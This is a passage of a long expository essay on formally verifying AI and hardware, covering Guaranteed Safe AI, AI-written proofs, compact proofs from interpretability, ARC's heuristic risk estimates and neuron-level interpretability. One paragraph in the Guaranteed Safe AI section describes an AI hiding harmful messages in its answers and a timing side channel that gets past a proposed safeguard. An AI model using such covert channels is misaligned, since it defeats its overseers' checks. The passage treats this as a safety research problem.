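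His second objection is that the most worrying threats are too complex to model. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, he argues, someone would have to simulate years of its effects on a whole human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. A chatbot may be even harder to model, because its developers can't know where people will repeat its answers, and even a genuine photograph can mislead out of context. Even with a good model, collecting its starting data could be impractical.

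Nora Ammann, a co-author of the original proposal, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be useful without being exact. For example, it may be enough to know that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. For a virus, she suggests checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, and rejecting it if so. This is an over-approximation, like Intel's decision to treat all other data as secret, because it would also reject some useful gene therapies. But it addresses only one way a sequence can cause harm, and even this check is beyond current science. Steve Omohundro, another co-author, would avoid the prediction by having a safety board approve a list of sequences and proving only that the machine makes nothing else.

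Dickson also accuses the proposal's supporters of promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe points out that the paper allows probabilistic specifications and guarantees, which seems a fair correction. But Ammann largely agrees with the critics about chatbots. She doesn't consider the approach promising for chatbots because natural language is too open a domain for anyone to specify safety formally. She recommends it for electrical grids, supply chains and other areas that scientists understand well.

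This concession matters a lot because language models prompted much of the concern. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the proposal was drafted, complains that its advocates defend its feasibility by talking about closed, well-understood domains, but argue for its importance by saying that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees. He called the proposal "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Omohundro's side thought this unfair to a programme barely a year old.

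A commenter on Dickson's essay made what may be the best technical objection. Programmers can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. But to prove that it never sends a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database, they would need to know every way the rest of the world can break. Spectre was a problem of this kind, because each instruction was permitted and the harm came from a side effect that the specification omitted.

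In the debate, Ammann considers an AI that hides harmful messages in its solutions to problems. Her remedy is to accept a solution only with a proof that it is the only correct one. The AI can then give that answer or decline, so it communicates at most one bit. A commenter noticed that the AI could still send information by answering some questions faster than others. As with Spectre, the specification covered the content of the output but not its timing.

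Dickson's last objection is that a customer can't tell whether a proof applies to the machine in front of them, let alone to a chatbot they use over the internet. Ammann suggests tamper-resistant hardware and cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system. These would help, but people would have to trust the hardware too.

### When proofs became cheap

Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but not soon enough with models and specifications. Two years later, the forecast about proofs looks right. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026).

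The specifications came from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to find crashes. According to OpenNET's report (2026), a program converted each test into a formal statement, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could cause a failure. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed. Engineers can state the property "the program never crashes", like Intel's leak property, without saying what the program is for. Proving it does not establish that a library gives the right answers.

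AI systems can also write the specifications, but a proof checker can't establish whether they match what people intended. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) gives the extreme case of a condition defined as "true". Every program satisfies it, so a checker will accept the proof, and a quick automatic test that the proof refers to a condition in the specification won't catch the problem. *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written verified code, contains a subtler error. A language model required a number k to be less than the number of distinct items in a list, although k could also equal it. A proof based on that condition would not cover the case where the two are equal.

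Translating ordinary language causes similar trouble in mathematics. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) reports that the formal version of OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow does not match the written one. The theorem is still proved if only the argument differs, but if the translation changes the theorem, the checker has verified a different result. The paper also proves that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Like the NP-completeness of network verification, this is a worst-case result and doesn't show how often translations fail in practice.

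In 1979, DeMillo, Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that people come to believe a proof by reading, criticising and using it. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) applies that argument to AI-written mathematics. Omohundro blames the 1979 paper for setting computer science back by decades. Intel's experience supports him on proofs, since Intel's worked although nobody read the enormous expressions inside them. But DeMillo and Lipton have a point about specifications, which a person does need to read.

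A research programme that Dalrymple launched, similar to the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal, has moved in this direction. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds it, and Ammann now directs it. The programme originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified gatekeeper. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann writes that timely international agreement has become less likely. The programme has moved £18 million from training AI models to general tools for modelling and proof, and its applications begin with cybersecurity. This is close to what Dickson thought formal verification could do well, though Ammann still aims to cover physical systems such as power grids.

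Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, so the programme is also developing ways for people to examine these. Tolmach and Klaus also see specification and modelling as the new bottleneck in *The proof is in the spec* (2026), although their company sells help with both.

AI can help people examine a specification by looking for cases where two versions disagree, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggested in 2024. For a queue in a chip, it might find that only one version allows a full queue to overwrite old data, and an engineer would know at once which version is right. For harmful advice, it might find the case of a patient who wants to stop life-prolonging treatment. Explaining how to stop safely would be harmful under one definition and refusing to explain would be harmful under the other, so people would still have to decide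 between them.

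## A small transformer: how understanding shortens a proof

Even when engineers can state exactly what a network should do, a proof that it does so may be too long to carry out. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to pick the largest of several numbers, a task that is easy to specify. The researchers worked out how the transformers did it and used what they learned to shorten proofs about the transformers' accuracy.

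Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which algorithm a trained network runs by studying its weights and activations. In the AXRP podcast episode *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), Gross describes this work as compressing explanations of models, and proofs as a way to measure the compression. Someone who understands how a network works shouldn't have to try every input.

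The main experiment used 151 transformers, trained from different random starting points. Each received four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and had to output the largest. Training used less than 2.5% of the 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. The simplest proof runs the network on every input. This takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations and gives the exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%, or about 13,000 wrong answers per network. With twenty numbers instead of four, the same proof would take about 2^70 times as much computation as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

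### Attending to the largest number and copying it

Each transformer has one attention layer and no groups of neurons after it. The network gives each of the four numbers an attention weight, and the weights add up to 1. Each number contributes points to each of the 64 possible answers, and the network averages these contributions using the weights. A direct path adds a few points that depend only on the last number. The network outputs the answer with the most points.

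Gross and colleagues found that the networks attend mostly to the largest number and copy whatever they attend to. On average, increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. Copying a number adds about 22 points more to that answer's score than to a typical other answer's.

Suppose the input is 50, 7, 49, 12. The 50 gets about 77% of the attention, the 49 gets about 23%, and the others get almost none. The answer 50 therefore leads 49 by roughly (0.77 − 0.23) × 22, or 12 points. The direct path typically contributes only two or three points, so the network answers correctly. But if the input is 50, 49, 49, 49, the three 49s together get about 47% of the attention, so the lead shrinks to between one and two points and the direct path could reverse it. These figures are averages, but they show why inputs are harder when the largest number is only slightly larger than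 the rest.

### Proving many inputs at once

A much shorter proof checks only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Suppose the network answers both 50, 7, 7, 12 and 50, 31, 31, 12 correctly. If the order of the numbers doesn't matter, it must also answer 50, 7, 31, 12 correctly.

To see why, compare the right answer, 50, with any wrong answer. The lead of the right answer is a weighted average, so it is positive exactly when a certain sum is positive, with one term for each number in the input. Let A be the terms for 50 and 12 together, and let s(7) and s(31) be the terms for the other two. Then

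A + s(7) + s(31) = ½ [A + 2s(7)] + ½ [A + 2s(31)].

Both brackets are positive because the network gets the two simpler inputs right. The left side is therefore positive too, so the wrong answer scores lower than the right one.

There are at most 64^3, or 262,144, ways to choose the three numbers. The proof, which Gross and colleagues call the cubic proof, takes about 34 million operations and shows that average accuracy is at least 95.31%. For networks that pick the largest of twenty numbers, it took less than two minutes, and the proven lower bound was 88.4%.

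This proof relies mainly on structure that engineers designed. The equation holds whatever weights training produces, because attention takes a weighted average. The learned algorithm matters when the proof accounts for the order of the numbers, which can affect the result slightly. The proof assumes the worst possible order, which loses little accuracy because the networks learned to almost ignore position.

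### What shorter proofs give up

Gross and colleagues shortened the proof further by using the learned algorithm to avoid trying every possible third number. A number well below the largest gets so little attention that the proof can assume the worst effect any such number could have and check that once. If the two numbers are too close, the proof counts the network as wrong.

Other shortcuts replace part of the network with an approximation. For example, the table of attention scores has one component about 620 times as strong as the next. A proof can keep this component and bound the effect of the rest. Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 combinations of shortcuts. They also tested their approach on 604 more networks, with inputs of five, ten or twenty numbers. The results table shows a selection for inputs of four numbers.

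| Strategy | Operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic proof | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Avoid trying every third number | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without the averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Approximate the direct path, with a crude bound on the error | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The averaging trick gives a better lower limit for the sum of two related quantities. Suppose the first quantity is 0 in case A and 10 in case B, while the second is within 0.1 of 10 in case A and within 0.1 of 0 in case B. Their sum is never below 9.9, but adding their separate minimums gives a limit of only −0.1. The trick moves the second quantity's average in each case over to the first quantity. The first is then always 10, the second is always between −0.1 and 0.1, and adding their minimums gives 9.9. In the experiment, this doubled the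 proved accuracy with almost no extra computation.

A wrong description of the network can lead to a low bound but not to a false proof. Intel's engineers had the same protection when they chose which wires to blank out with X. In one group of strategies, the bounds tended to be higher for networks whose attention tables were closer to the single component the proof assumed. But across all strategies, proofs that used more understanding had lower bounds, because they also left out more detail.

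A tester could estimate a network's accuracy to within about 0.02 percentage points from 100,000 random inputs, which is far more informative than a proof that accuracy is at least 70.2%. Unlike the estimate, the proof is certain, and because it bounds groups of inputs separately, it can also bound accuracy when some groups become more common. But Gross and colleagues mostly treat the bounds as a measure of how well they understand the network.

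### Small errors at their worst

A description like "attend to larger numbers and copy them" leaves out many small effects with no known pattern. Gross and colleagues call these effects structureless errors and consider them a key obstacle to compact proofs.

The table of attention scores, for example, is the product of several tables of weights. Replacing this product with its main component causes only a small error. But if a proof simplifies each table of weights separately, it must allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way. This made the limit on the error orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proved accuracy became useless.

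Suppose a calculation adds up a hundred errors, each either +0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are random and independent, the total is typically about 0.1 in size. A proof must allow for 1, in case all the signs are the same. The problem is worse when errors pass through many layers. If each layer can double the existing error and add up to 0.01 of its own, the worst-case error after ten layers is 0.01 × (2^10 − 1), or about 10. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason why the real errors stay small.

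### Why errors do not build up in digital logic

Digital circuits avoid this problem because each gate restores its signal. Suppose a chip represents 0 by 0 volts and 1 by 1 volt. Its gates output at least 0.9 volts for a 1, and treat any input above 0.7 volts as a 1. If noise lowers a signal from 0.9 to 0.75 volts, the next gate still treats it as a 1 and outputs at least 0.9 volts, so the error doesn't accumulate. If each gate instead passed on its input minus a thousandth of a volt, a 1 could become a 0 after a thousand gates.

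Engineers have to check that noise stays within these margins. They can then treat every wire as exactly 0 or 1, which is why Intel's proofs about the Core i7 could use human-written models of the logic and ignore voltages.

A network runs on digital hardware too, so its stored numbers don't drift. The errors in a compact proof are differences between the network and a simpler description of it, and these can spread from layer to layer. If the description gives a ReLU neuron an input of 3 and the true input is 3.01, the outputs also differ by 0.01. A neuron that is off removes small errors, since inputs of −3 and −3.01 both give 0. Picking the highest-scoring answer also removes any error too small to change the winner. But nothing in the design forces activations back to a few fixed values after each layer. Training may have produced some error correction, but a proof can use it only if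 someone finds out how it works.

### Using proofs to compare explanations

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used compact proofs to compare explanations of the same networks. They trained 100 small networks to combine permutations, which are ways of reordering objects. Each network received two permutations of five objects and had to output the single permutation equivalent to doing one after the other. Five objects have 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 possible input pairs.

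Two earlier groups had proposed different explanations of how such networks work. Wu and colleagues found structure that both had missed, and turned their explanation into a proof. Their program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. This network is so symmetrical that a single run shows how far the right answer leads on every input. The program then calculates a limit on how much the real network can differ from the ideal one. If the lead is 5 points and the difference can reduce it by at most 3, the real network must also be right.

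The proof took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds for running every input. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks, while a proof based on one of the earlier explanations guaranteed 0% for all of them. Saving a second and a half has little practical value, but Wu and colleagues' proof also exposed gaps in their understanding. When it failed, they often found that the network departed from their explanation, for instance because it lacked some of the expected combinations of neurons.

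A correct explanation can still yield a low bound if researchers turn it into an unnecessarily pessimistic proof. Wu and colleagues say that the earlier explanation describes part of what the networks do. They also repeated its supporters' experiments, which tested the explanation by changing a network's activations. The results were similar even for a network that the explanation could not fit, so those experiments were weak evidence for it.

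Another approach is to change the network until it fits the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) lists forthcoming work by Jaburi and others on fine-tuning networks to match their interpretation. This resembles training a network to have tight bounds. The proof would then apply to the fine-tuned network, not the original. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that nobody yet knows how to get informative compact proofs for much larger models.

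### A language model with 33 million parameters

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to automate the explanation, using a language model that writes short stories. The model has 33 million parameters, about 85,000 times fewer than Kimi K3.1 Pro. The researchers trained a crosscoder, a second network that describes the activations in many layers as combinations of a few features from a shared list of 1,536. A general procedure then turns this description into a proof. If εₗ is the limit on the description's error after layer l, then

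εₗ ≤ Kₗ × εₗ₋₁ + δₗ

where Kₗ is the most by which the layer can magnify an existing error and δₗ is the new error it adds. The example of an error that doubles in each layer has K = 2 and δ = 0.01.

Part of the new error comes from features that affect the same neuron. Suppose one feature contributes 3 to a neuron's total and another contributes −2. The neuron outputs max(0, 3 − 2) = 1, but applying the max to each contribution separately and adding the results gives 3 + 0 = 3. The proof uses only the strongest feature at each neuron and counts the others as error.

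In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounted for an average of 30% of the combined size of the contributions. The researchers then trained the crosscoder with a penalty on the weaker contributions, leaving the language model unchanged. This raised the share to 60% with almost no increase in the crosscoder's error in describing the activations, or to 92% with about 25% more error.

This produced informative bounds for individual layers of neurons but not for the whole model. The explicit formula for errors from interacting features also covers only these layers, and the researchers have just begun to extend it to attention.

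### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, funded Gross and colleagues' project. But in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, ARC calls provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal. It wants to replace them with heuristic estimates, which assume that quantities are unrelated until someone points out a connection. For the hundred errors of 0.01, a heuristic estimate would give a typical total of about 0.1 instead of the worst case of 1. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) call heuristic arguments "uncertain and defeasible" and proofs "confident and final". *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) argues that a short heuristic argument can exist even when there is no short proof.

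ARC is especially interested in rare disasters. *Competing with sampling*, ARC's account of its 2025 research, gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only if three conditions hold at once. If the conditions are independent and each has a probability of one in a million, the catastrophe has a probability of 10^−18. Random testing would take about 10^18 samples to find it, but testers can estimate the three probabilities separately with a few million samples. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* explains that ARC hopes to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and then train the model until the estimate is acceptably small.

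*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) makes this work for networks with random weights. Its method calculates the average output over random inputs without running the network on any of them. For a single neuron that outputs max(0, x), where x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. For a whole network, the method carries a summary of the activations from layer to layer, including their averages, their spread and how they vary together.

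For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions were roughly 10 to 100 times more efficient than sampling. With eight layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. The method was particularly good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. It estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 to within 30%, using about as much computation as 5,700 samples, which would usually contain no such event.

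The most serious objection is that training does not leave the weights random. Training, or an attacker, could produce a network in which ARC's three conditions always occur together. The catastrophe would then have a probability of one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. A few million random tests could expose this mistake, but not if each condition had a probability of one in a trillion.

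ARC's answer is to give the estimator an explanation of the network's structure, including connections like this one. The explanation could be as large as the network and just as hard for people to read. ARC hopes that an algorithm could build it during training, using about as much compute as training does. But ARC's main conjecture still relies on the word "mechanistic", which ARC has not formally defined.

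Wu, Lecomte and colleagues acknowledge that trained networks remain a key challenge. When they used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the method worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the weights were no longer random. An incomplete explanation is also more dangerous in an estimate than in a compact proof. Omissions can only lower a proof's bound, but an estimator that leaves out a connection may give a disaster a probability of almost zero.

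## Looking for checkable parts in processors and large language models

Compact proofs and ARC's estimates both depend on someone first explaining how a network is organised. Intel's engineers could start from the clusters that the Core i7's designers had defined. Someone with only the finished chip or network must find its parts before proving anything about them. Chips are useful for testing methods of finding parts, because people can compare the results with the real design.

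### Studying a processor as if it were a brain

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor used in the Apple I. Enthusiasts had photographed a 6502 and reconstructed its transistors and wires, so Jonas and Kording could simulate all 3,510 transistors and record what each one did at every moment. No neuroscientist can do this with a human brain. They ran the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on the simulated chip.

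"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment that disabled one transistor at a time in a simulated processor and checked whether each of three video games still started. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered for only one or two of the games. These results show which games need a transistor, but not what the transistor does. Donkey Kong is a program in memory, and a transistor that only Donkey Kong needs may belong to an adder that the other games happen not to use in their first few seconds. Calling it a "Donkey Kong transistor", as a neuroscientist might label a similar cell, would therefore be misleading.

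Jonas and Kording also compared each transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, much as neuroscientists compare a neuron's firing with what an animal sees. The switching of a few transistors was strongly related to brightness, although none of them was designed to represent it. When they averaged the activity over regions of the chip, they found rhythms like those in brain recordings.

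Some of Jonas and Kording's results were correct. When they summarised the activity of the whole chip as a few overlapping patterns, some of the patterns matched the clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. But none of the methods revealed that the chip has registers, an arithmetic unit and an instruction decoder, or how these work together to run a program. Jonas and Kording already had all the data, so more would not have helped.

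Their choice of experiments may explain part of the failure. A game exercises most of the processor at once. An engineer with an unknown chip would start with something much simpler, such as setting two inputs to 1 and checking for an output of 2.

### Recovering a design from its gates

*RTLREX* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a narrower problem. The system starts with a netlist, or with a table listing a circuit's output for every input, and tries to write readable RTL that does the same thing. A language model directs the work, using specialised tools to choose inputs, observe outputs and fit formulas. An equivalence checker then compares the new RTL with the original.

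One of the tables has eight input bits and therefore 256 rows. The tool tries reading the lower four bits as a number a and the upper four as a number b. When b is 4, the output rises by 4 each time a rises by 1. This fits 4 × a but not a + 4 or a² + 4, so the tool tests a × b on all 256 rows and finds that it matches every one.

For a harder circuit, the automatic tools found no formula. The language model pieced one together from its own experiments, but the checker rejected it. The model then tested one pair of inputs that adds up to 511 and another that adds up to 512. The first sum contributed 511 to the output, and the second contributed −512. This showed that the circuit stores the sum as a signed ten-bit number, which can't go above 511. After the model corrected its formula, the RTL passed.

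On 30 netlists from a 2022 contest, one earlier tool recovered 23 designs and another recovered 26. RTLREX recovered all 30, with a proof of equivalence for each. The count of 26 may overstate that tool's success, because it accepts a design if its checker runs out of time without finding a counterexample. The largest netlist has 91,584 gates, and RTLREX reduced it to a sum of 13 products.

Recovering the arithmetic also made the proofs shorter and easier, as understanding the computation does for compact proofs. Comparing the circuits directly settled only 15 of the 30 cases. For the largest netlist, RTLREX built an intermediate circuit that shares most of its gates with the original but adds the products in a more orderly way. One checker proved that the intermediate circuit matches the original, and another used the orderly additions to prove that it matches the RTL.

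RTLREX produced correct RTL for all 100 tables, but only 80 of the descriptions used whole-number arithmetic or other recognisable operations. The other 20 were correct formulas about individual bits, which are not much more informative than a netlist. Without the specialised tools, the same language model produced correct RTL for 81 tables, and 74 of those descriptions were readable.

RTLREX relies heavily on human design choices. Engineers build circuits from a fairly small stock of operations and store numbers in standard formats, so a tool can try a list of likely functions. Synthesis removes the formulas but keeps the circuit's inputs, outputs and function. The circuits in these tests also have no memory, so their outputs depend only on the current inputs and earlier experiments don't affect later ones. The 6502 has registers and runs programs, which makes it a much harder case than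 a multiplier with more gates.

The equivalence check needs none of this, and it passed the 20 bit-level descriptions as readily as the others. The result was readable because of the designed structure.

### What a part of a transformer would need

To check a language model piece by piece, researchers would need parts with a contract like that of the Core i7's execution cluster. Such a contract consists of a limited set of signals, a precise statement of what the part does with them, and a proof that the statement holds as long as the other parts meet the interface assumptions.

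A transformer's layers look like natural candidates, since engineers designed them and each one is easy to find in the code. The trouble is in how they communicate. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the list of numbers for one token after layer i as

rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

where aᵢ is what the layer's attention adds and mᵢ is what its neurons add. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, the stream has 4,096 numbers per token, and the attention and neurons of all 32 layers add to it. Each layer reads the total of everything that came before.

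A wire in a chip normally has one source, so an engineer can trace what sets its value. In a language model, many components can write to the same place in the residual stream. Suppose an early layer adds 5 to one place to record that the subject of a sentence is plural, and a late layer reads that place. If 30 other components can each add or subtract up to 0.2 there, together they can cancel the signal. They probably don't in practice, but a proof about the late layer would need a limit on what each of them can write.

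A layer also rescales the stream before reading it, dividing every number by the square root of the average square. If the stream held only the numbers 3 and 4, the 3 would become about 0.85. If another layer changed the 4 to 12, the 3 would instead become about 0.34. So a component can affect what another reads without writing to the same place.

The rescaling at least guarantees that each layer's inputs have a fixed overall size, apart from multipliers fixed during training. Researchers could use this as an interface assumption that holds whatever the other layers do. But this assumption allows a vast range of inputs that no text would produce, and a useful property may fail on some of them. Intel's engineers had the same problem with impossible states, which their invariant had to exclude.

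Even if researchers could isolate a group of neurons, they might not be able to tell which job it does. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap, which is called superposition. For example, two neurons can represent three features as the equally spaced directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To measure how strongly a feature is present, a later neuron multiplies each activation by the matching number in that feature's direction and adds the results. If only the second feature is present, this gives 1 for that feature and −0.5 for the other two, and a ReLU turns the negative values into 0.

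If the second and third features are both present, the activations add up to (−1, 0), and the measurement gives only 0.5 for each. The scheme therefore works well only if the features rarely occur together. Its contract would need an assumption about the texts people write, as well as one about the signals from other parts of the network.

### Small circuits in a language model

Arora and colleagues show that superposition may be less of an obstacle than many researchers thought. They looked for the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses to match a verb to its subject. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They estimated from 300 pairs of sentences how much each neuron contributes to this preference, kept the most important ones, and fixed all the others at their average activations. They then measured faithfulness on 40 new pairs:

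faithfulness = (preference with the circuit − preference with no neurons) ÷ (preference with the full model − preference with no neurons)

Here "no neurons" means that every neuron stays at its average. If the full model scores the right verb 5 points above the wrong one, the circuit scores it 4.8 points above, and the model with no neurons scores it 1 point above, then faithfulness is (4.8 − 1) ÷ (5 − 1), or 95%.

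About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness. When Arora and colleagues held those 200 constant and left the rest running, almost all of the preference disappeared. They count a neuron separately for each token, so the number of different neurons may be smaller.

Earlier researchers had usually concluded that circuits made of neurons are too large to be useful, so they trained sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that, like the crosscoder in the story-writing model, describe activations as combinations of a few features. Arora and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the earlier researchers' choice to measure the output of each group of neurons after the model mixes it for the residual stream. Using the activations before the mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better way of estimating each neuron's importance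 then closed the remaining gap with the autoencoders.

Arora and colleagues also studied two-step questions. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, for example, a model can go from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. They found small sets of neurons for steps such as getting from a city to its state, and they could change the model's answer by changing those neurons. This is much better evidence than the correlation between a transistor and a bright pixel, because it predicts what an intervention will do.

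The circuit is still some way from a contract. It works when every other neuron stays at a single value, its average, whereas Intel's engineers could set a wire to X and get a result that covered every value the wire could have. The faithfulness score is also an average over a few dozen sentences built from templates, and the 200 neurons may do other things in other sentences.

### Goodfire's case that most neurons are readable

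In autumn 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that most neurons in language models have an understandable job. Based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative direction of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Goodfire found similar results in much larger models, including Kimi K3.

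These numbers are far higher than earlier ones. In 2023, Anthropic's researchers rated neurons in a small one-layer model for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. The same year, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata attributes the increase to better tools and newer models, but the studies also used different criteria, so the rise from 1.7% to 90% isn't a reliable measure of progress.

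Much of the essay reinterprets old evidence for superposition. The most famous example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both. Cammarata also retrained the network with modern changes to its architecture but the same size and training data. In the last layer, 99% to 100% of the new version's neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none of the original's.

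Other neurons seem to have several functions because a single function gradually expanded. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This would puzzle a researcher who saw only the trained neuron. Cammarata explains it by following the neuron through training, which is rather like reading a chip design's revision history.

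The percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the auditors include. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and associated people. Auditors' tools can also err in the other direction. One tool wrongly assigned unrelated jobs to a Titanic neuron because it used only earlier words, when the neuron was often predicting that the next word would be "boat". Cammarata acknowledges these problems and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

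*Media Monitor* also reports that Chris Potts of Stanford described the essay as little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton and Cammarata are probably measuring different things. Someone can know that a neuron responds to the Titanic without knowing why its activation is 2.3 in one sentence and 0.4 in the next, or how that value affects the thousands of neurons that receive it.

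In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous critic testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire used. A second Goodfire post found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in mixture-of-experts models raises the prediction error by only 2.9%. This suggests that a few neurons account for most of the model's prediction on any one token. But the average could hide large errors on rare texts, which matter most for safety. The critic suggests testing on nonsense, on prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. An explanation would pass if it predicted the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt alone does.

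### Plausible explanations of random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis without the proper statistical correction found apparent brain activity in response. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem. Several common methods, including sparse autoencoders and even some experiments that intervene on a network, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

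Tests for meaningful parts can succeed even on a random network. Suppose a researcher trains a simple classifier to tell from a network's activations whether a sentence has a plural subject. The sentence contains that information, and a random network scrambles it without necessarily destroying it, so the classifier may succeed even though the network doesn't use the distinction. Similarly, a random neuron will respond to some inputs more strongly than others, and a person or language model asked what the top inputs have in common will often find an answer.

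The obvious check is to run the same analysis on an untrained copy of the network. If half of the copy's neurons also counted as readable, a figure of 90% for the trained network would mean much less. The paper also recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate that has a stated uncertainty and must outperform alternative explanations. RTLREX avoids the problem more simply, because its equivalence checker rejects plausible but wrong descriptions of a circuit. No such checker exists for most explanations of language models, because a description like "responds to the Titanic" does not specify what number the neuron should output.

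### Training a network with fewer connections

Developers can train a network so that its parts are easier to separate, instead of searching for parts in a finished one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be exactly zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could therefore read from only a few places in the residual stream and write to only a few.

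The researchers then took a set of simple tasks and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each one. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers that predicted the training text equally well.

One task is to end quoted text in a program with the same kind of quotation mark that began it. At the opening mark, one neuron in the first layer signals that there is a quotation mark, and another signals whether it is single or double. Much later, an attention operation uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where the model uses it to choose the closing mark. An engineer could draw this as a small block diagram.

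Another circuit determines how many square brackets the model closes at the end of a nested list. It detects opening brackets and averages the detections over the text so far. Suppose it closes two brackets whenever the average is above 0.15. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the circuit correctly closes two, but two among 100 tokens give 0.02, so it closes too few. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that the model would make mistakes on long lists, and it did.

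Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models with similar abilities. They have not yet kept the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training for sparsity, like training for tight bounds, produces a different and usually less capable network. They have begun trying to link sparse models to existing dense ones, which would avoid replacing the dense models. A proof about the sparse model would then apply to the dense one only if a second proof showed that the two correspond.

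### Two laboratories change direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team describes progress as disappointing, both in its own work and elsewhere. Some of its reasons concern the search for parts. Features can be spread over several layers as well as several neurons. Sparse autoencoders also describe a network imperfectly, and the team sees no sign that this error will go away.

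When researchers disable one component of a network, others may partly take over its work, so the output changes less than the component's normal contribution would suggest. This makes a network even harder to study by disabling components than the 6502 was. Language models also increasingly work through long chains of reasoning and calls to other programs, so an explanation of a single step covers less of what they do. The team thought that inherently interpretable models showed no sign of becoming cheap enough for the most capable systems.

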